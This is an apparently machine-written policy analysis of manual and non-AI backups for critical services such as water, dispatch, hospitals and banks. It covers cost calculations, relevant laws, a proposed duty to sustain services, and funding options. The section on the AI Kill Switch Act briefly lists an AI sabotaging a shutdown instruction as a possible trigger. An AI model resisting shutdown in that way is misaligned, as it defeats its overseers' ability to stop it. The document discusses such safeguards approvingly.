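| 4 | Hills | 8,000 | $6 million | 6.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| All 9 | All three | 40,000 | $30 million | 3.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

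If the yearly probability is 4% and the backup works four times in five, hiring all nine operators just about pays for itself. But the utility would do better to hire five and arrange tankers for Hills, because the last four operators cost $400,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of only $192,000. This kind of calculation always favours densely populated areas. If Hills has a dialysis clinic, the figure of $750 a person is too low there.

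Improving r, the chance that the backup works, may be a better use of money than hiring. If $100,000 a year of drills raises r from 50% to 80%, the break-even for all nine operators falls from 6% to 4.2%, including the cost of the drills. The operators may also be useful in ordinary years. If they repair leaks that would otherwise cost the utility half their pay, the break-even halves.

Float switches might be cheaper still if they cut the manual work enough for the twelve existing operators to run all 40 sites. Assuming the switches cost $40,000 a site, last 20 years and need $120,000 a year in maintenance across all sites, they would cost about $200,000 a year and break even at 0.7%.

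Nobody knows p, because there are no records of how often utilities lose an AI for three months, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 is a single event. A board would probably find it easier to judge whether such a loss will happen more often than once in 40 years than to estimate p directly. Once in 40 years is the break-even rate for the first three operators when the backup works four times in five.

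A manual backup is not always worth its cost. NERL estimated that handling 80% of Britain's flight plans by hand would cost £10.75 million a year, and the failure of August 2023 cost £75 million to £100 million. A manual backup that prevented 80% of that loss would pay for itself only if such failures happened at least once every five and a half to seven and a half years. The review panel was probably right to accept that full manual replacement was not justified.

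### The case against backups without AI

A working AI may save more lives than the people who replace it, in which case a needless switch to the backup will cost some. Suppose that for every 1,000 emergency calls, 2 patients die avoidably with a working AI, 5 with dispatchers on paper and 12 with an AI that has gone wrong. If the supervisor thinks the AI has gone wrong with probability q, the expected deaths from keeping it on are

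12q + 2(1 − q)

This equals the 5 deaths expected with dispatchers when q is 0.3. She should therefore switch to dispatchers if she thinks the chance that the AI has gone wrong is above 30%, and otherwise leave the AI on.

That is a reason to use the backup sparingly, but the ambulance service still needs one, because when the AI has stopped altogether, the only alternative to dispatchers on paper is no dispatch at all. The AI's average results may also overstate how well it works in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems designed to handle statistical uncertainty struggle when failures cascade beyond what their training assumed. If an AI normally does better than dispatchers but does worse in a flood, the service needs the dispatchers most during the flood. An operator would have to check this against its own past emergencies.

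The risk to life from switching matters most in emergency dispatch and intensive care, and much less in services that can safely pause, such as payments.

Others would rather spend the money on making the primary system fail less often. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* traces the nationwide ground stop of November 2026 to a single router. It proposes using AI models to find similar chokepoints in critical infrastructure, rank them and fix the worst first.

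Whether fixing the causes of AI failure is better than building a backup depends on how much of the risk can be fixed. Suppose the water utility has a 5% chance each year of losing its AI for three months, an expected loss of $1.5 million a year. Faults that engineers could remove account for 2 of the 5 percentage points. The other 3 come from government orders, suppliers that withdraw the model, and unforeseen causes. Removing every fixable fault would reduce the expected loss to $0.9 million, while a backup that works four times in five would reduce it to $0.3 million. If 4.5 of the 5 points were fixable, repairs would reduce it to $0.15 million and be the better choice at the same price.

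Repairs will therefore probably suit services whose faults are mostly short and familiar, such as AI note-taking. An operator that loses a rented model for a long time can do little about the cause and needs a backup. Searching for chokepoints would help in either case, since a chokepoint may also be a shared dependency.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the research organisation RAND, doubts that engineers can remove all the faults. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices engineers add. Jackson expects AI to make this worse, because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex. Elaborate backups could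 also cause accidents under Perrow's theory, because each connection they add is another way for failures to combine.

An idle backup also decays, and a networked one gives intruders another way in. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of getting into a hospital's AI system and, independently, a 2% chance of getting into its backup. If both hold patient records, the yearly chance that somebody steals the records nearly doubles, to just under 4%. Paper forms and float switches don't add this risk, but it is serious for hospitals and banks that keep a second AI supplier or rule-based software on a network. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping its backup disconnected, though staff must then update the backup by hand and it may decay faster.

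Regular use is the best protection against decay. The water utility has six supply zones and could run a different one by hand each week, so that the staff would practise and the equipment would be used in every zone every six weeks. Running even Central, the largest zone, by hand would take only 27 of the 69 operator-hours available each day, although the operators would also have to fit in their other duties.

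Diversity also adds maintenance, because each system needs its own patches, spare parts and specialists. Staff must also check each pair of systems for anything they share, and while two systems form one pair, five form ten. A large bank may be able to manage this work. A rural clinic with one IT technician can't, and a second software system that she has no time to patch may do more harm than good. The clinic needs a simpler backup, such as printed forms and a phone.

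### What the law requires

Few laws require an operator to be able to work without AI, and some of the best-known provisions only permit or recommend a backup.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for a backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force, but the duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI may use backup plans to make it robust |
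| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Has applied to financial firms since January 2025 | Firms must test their continuity plans and prepare to leave suppliers |
| UK financial resilience rules | Fully in effect since March 2025 | Firms must keep important services within impact tolerances |
| US rules on health data and the power grid | In force | Operators must plan for emergencies or recovery, but not specifically for losing AI |
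| US and allied guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Operators should have fail-safes that don't use AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A bill in a House committee | The government would consider making AI developers prepare a backup |
| Perez's duty to sustain services | An academic proposal | Operators would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI |

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it dispatches emergency services or is a safety component in supplying water or electricity. Providers must make such systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. But Perez points out that redundancy is only one way they "may" do this, and that it "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table.

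The Act will also require operators to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions. An ambulance service could therefore be legally required to switch off its AI, but the Act does not require it to have enough dispatchers to handle calls without it.

Financial firms face stricter rules. DORA requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year. They also need an exit strategy for technology services that support critical functions, with a plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. A rented AI model would normally count as such a service. But a bank could comply by planning to switch to another company's AI model, so its exit plan may still depend on AI.

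The UK's rules on impact tolerances apply to the service as a whole. If losing an AI model for three weeks counts as a severe but plausible disruption, which is hard to deny after June 2026, a firm that relies on an AI model has to show that its service would survive the loss. But firms choose their own test scenarios, so supervisors have to notice when a firm leaves this one out.

Perez examined the US security rule for health data, the US grid's cybersecurity standards and the handbook that US bank examiners use for business continuity. They cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but none requires providers to be able to deliver their services without AI. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* also mentions a 2024 framework from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which covers all 16 critical infrastructure sectors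 and treats failures in an AI's design and implementation as one of three kinds of vulnerability. The framework is voluntary, like the allied guidance of December 2025.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS the power to order AI developers to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including an AI that sabotages an instruction to shut down and unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

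The bill would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider whether to require AI developers to be able to move an operation that depends on their AI to "a backup system or an earlier version". Even if the Secretary imposed the requirement, it would fall on the developer, who can't supply the extra nurses a hospital might need to work without AI. An earlier version of the model would help if only the newest one were dangerous, but it would still be AI from the same company.

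The bill would also make backups at hospitals and utilities more valuable, because it would create a new way for these institutions to lose their AI. Developers would have to notify affected users, but only where possible. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

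### Perez's duty to sustain essential services

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running when AI is unavailable. They would have to provide only a defined minimum, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Each sector would have its own rules for setting that minimum, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The authority that can order an AI to stop would need its own plan for working without the systems it stops.

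He adds two measures to limit what an AI can do before someone stops it. For specified actions, the law could require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a bank transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records offline, where the AI can't reach them, and test whether the records can be restored from those copies.

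A duty of this kind could correct much of the underinvestment. If the penalty for leaving 40,000 people without water were about as large as their $27 million loss, a backup would break even for the water utility at roughly the same probability of failure as for the town. Perez says existing continuity law imposes no such duty. That seems slightly too strong for UK finance, where impact tolerance rules already come close to imposing one and could serve as a model for other sectors.

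An operator could meet the duty on paper with a plan its staff can't carry out, so the regulator would have to require switch-off tests. The duty also provides no funding, so a small utility that couldn't afford the extra staff would have to break the law, raise its prices or give up the AI.

### What Carnegie and RAND recommend

In their Carnegie study of 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues mainly argue that governments, companies and non-governmental bodies should adopt resilience measures before AI is so deeply embedded in critical infrastructure that reversing course becomes prohibitively costly. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

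AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that needs AI to restore electricity could therefore be unable to do so if the blackout also shut down the data centre that runs the AI.

Pendleton and colleagues think current investment in AI is large enough to pay for resilience measures. That may be true for technology companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, but a town's water utility gets none of that money. Their case for acting early is stronger. If the utility waits until its experienced operators have left, training nine replacements for six months each will cost it $450,000 in wages before any of them can run a site.

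Jackson, at RAND, recommends judging AI by its *net benefit*, meaning what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He argues that a firm or country that adopts AI later but handles its failures better can overtake one that started first. Suppose one firm gains $10 million a year from AI and loses $4 million a year to incidents, while a second starts a year later, gains $8 million a year and loses $1 million. Their totals are equal seven years after the first firm starts, and the second leads from then on. Jackson calls for action by individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and every level of government, drawing on civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after September 2001.

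Jackson's argument is persuasive for losses that a firm bears itself. It is weaker for essential services, because a utility whose customers bear nine-tenths of the loss gains little by preventing it. His scenarios are also hypothetical, and he leaves aside how benefits and costs are divided among people within a country. Another, more general RAND paper, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), urges policymakers to make resilience (the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover) the central goal of AI policy instead of waiting to see what happens.

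### Who could pay

The water utility's nine operators would cost each of its 205,000 customers about $4.40 a year. If a regulator sets the price of water, it could let the utility add this to bills as part of the *regulated tariff*. The people the backup protects would then pay for it, and the funding would continue for as long as the staff were needed. But customers would pay whether or not the backup worked, so the regulator could make part of the money conditional on the utility passing a switch-off test.

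Tariffs work badly for small providers. A utility that serves 3,000 people and needs two more operators would have to charge about $67 a person, 15 times as much. Many of its customers may be unable to afford that, and a small hospital may have no price it can raise.

Grants can help cover these costs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, urges Congress to fund work by particularly vulnerable sectors, including local utilities. The paper is about cyber defence, but a similar grant could buy float switches, radios or a generator. Grants suit purchases better than wages, because nine operators hired with a three-year grant may lose their jobs in the fourth year. Even equipment needs money for maintenance after the grant ends.

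Operators can also share a *pooled reserve* of trained people. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. Society could then lack people for essential work. A reserve would keep some trained workers available.

Utilities can save money by sharing reserve operators if they are likely to lose their AI at different times. Suppose ten utilities share nine reserve operators, so each pays $90,000 a year instead of $900,000. If each utility has a 3% chance of needing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that two or more will need them in the same year is about 3.5%. But if all ten rent the same AI model and its supplier withdraws it, they will need 90 operators at once and have nine. A pool should therefore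 mix utilities that use different AI suppliers with some that use none. The reserve operators also need regular practice at each utility, because knowing how to run one treatment works is not enough to run another.

*Insurance* is the weakest of the four because it pays after the failure and doesn't keep water running during it. It also gives too little incentive to prepare. If the yearly probability of the loss is 5%, a backup that works four times in five reduces the utility's own expected loss by $120,000 a year. An insurer could hardly offer a larger discount, and the operators cost $900,000. Insurers may also limit or exclude such cover, since the failure of one widely used AI model could bring claims from thousands of customers on the same day. They could still help by asking for evidence of drills before they sell a policy.

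The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) may be the most practical effort for operators who can't pay at all. It brings together volunteers to help what it calls "cyber-poor" operators of services such as power, water and medical care, many of them small or rural. Its five working groups cover the consequences of failures, equipment suppliers, guidance for operators, unconventional remedies, and policy and incentives. The sprint runs from 3 September to 10 December 2026, and the organisers will publish findings and tools afterwards, so there are no results yet.

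The organisers think these operators are unlikely to use AI-powered defences and need different advice from large companies. They suggest better engineering, or simpler systems with fewer connections, on the principle that operators should disconnect what they can't protect. One group will consider a scheme to help operators replace old equipment that no longer gets security updates. Another is considering a "Day Without Internet", in which staff run the service by hand. For a small water utility, that might cost little more than a day's overtime, and it would show which pump or valve to spend the first grant on.
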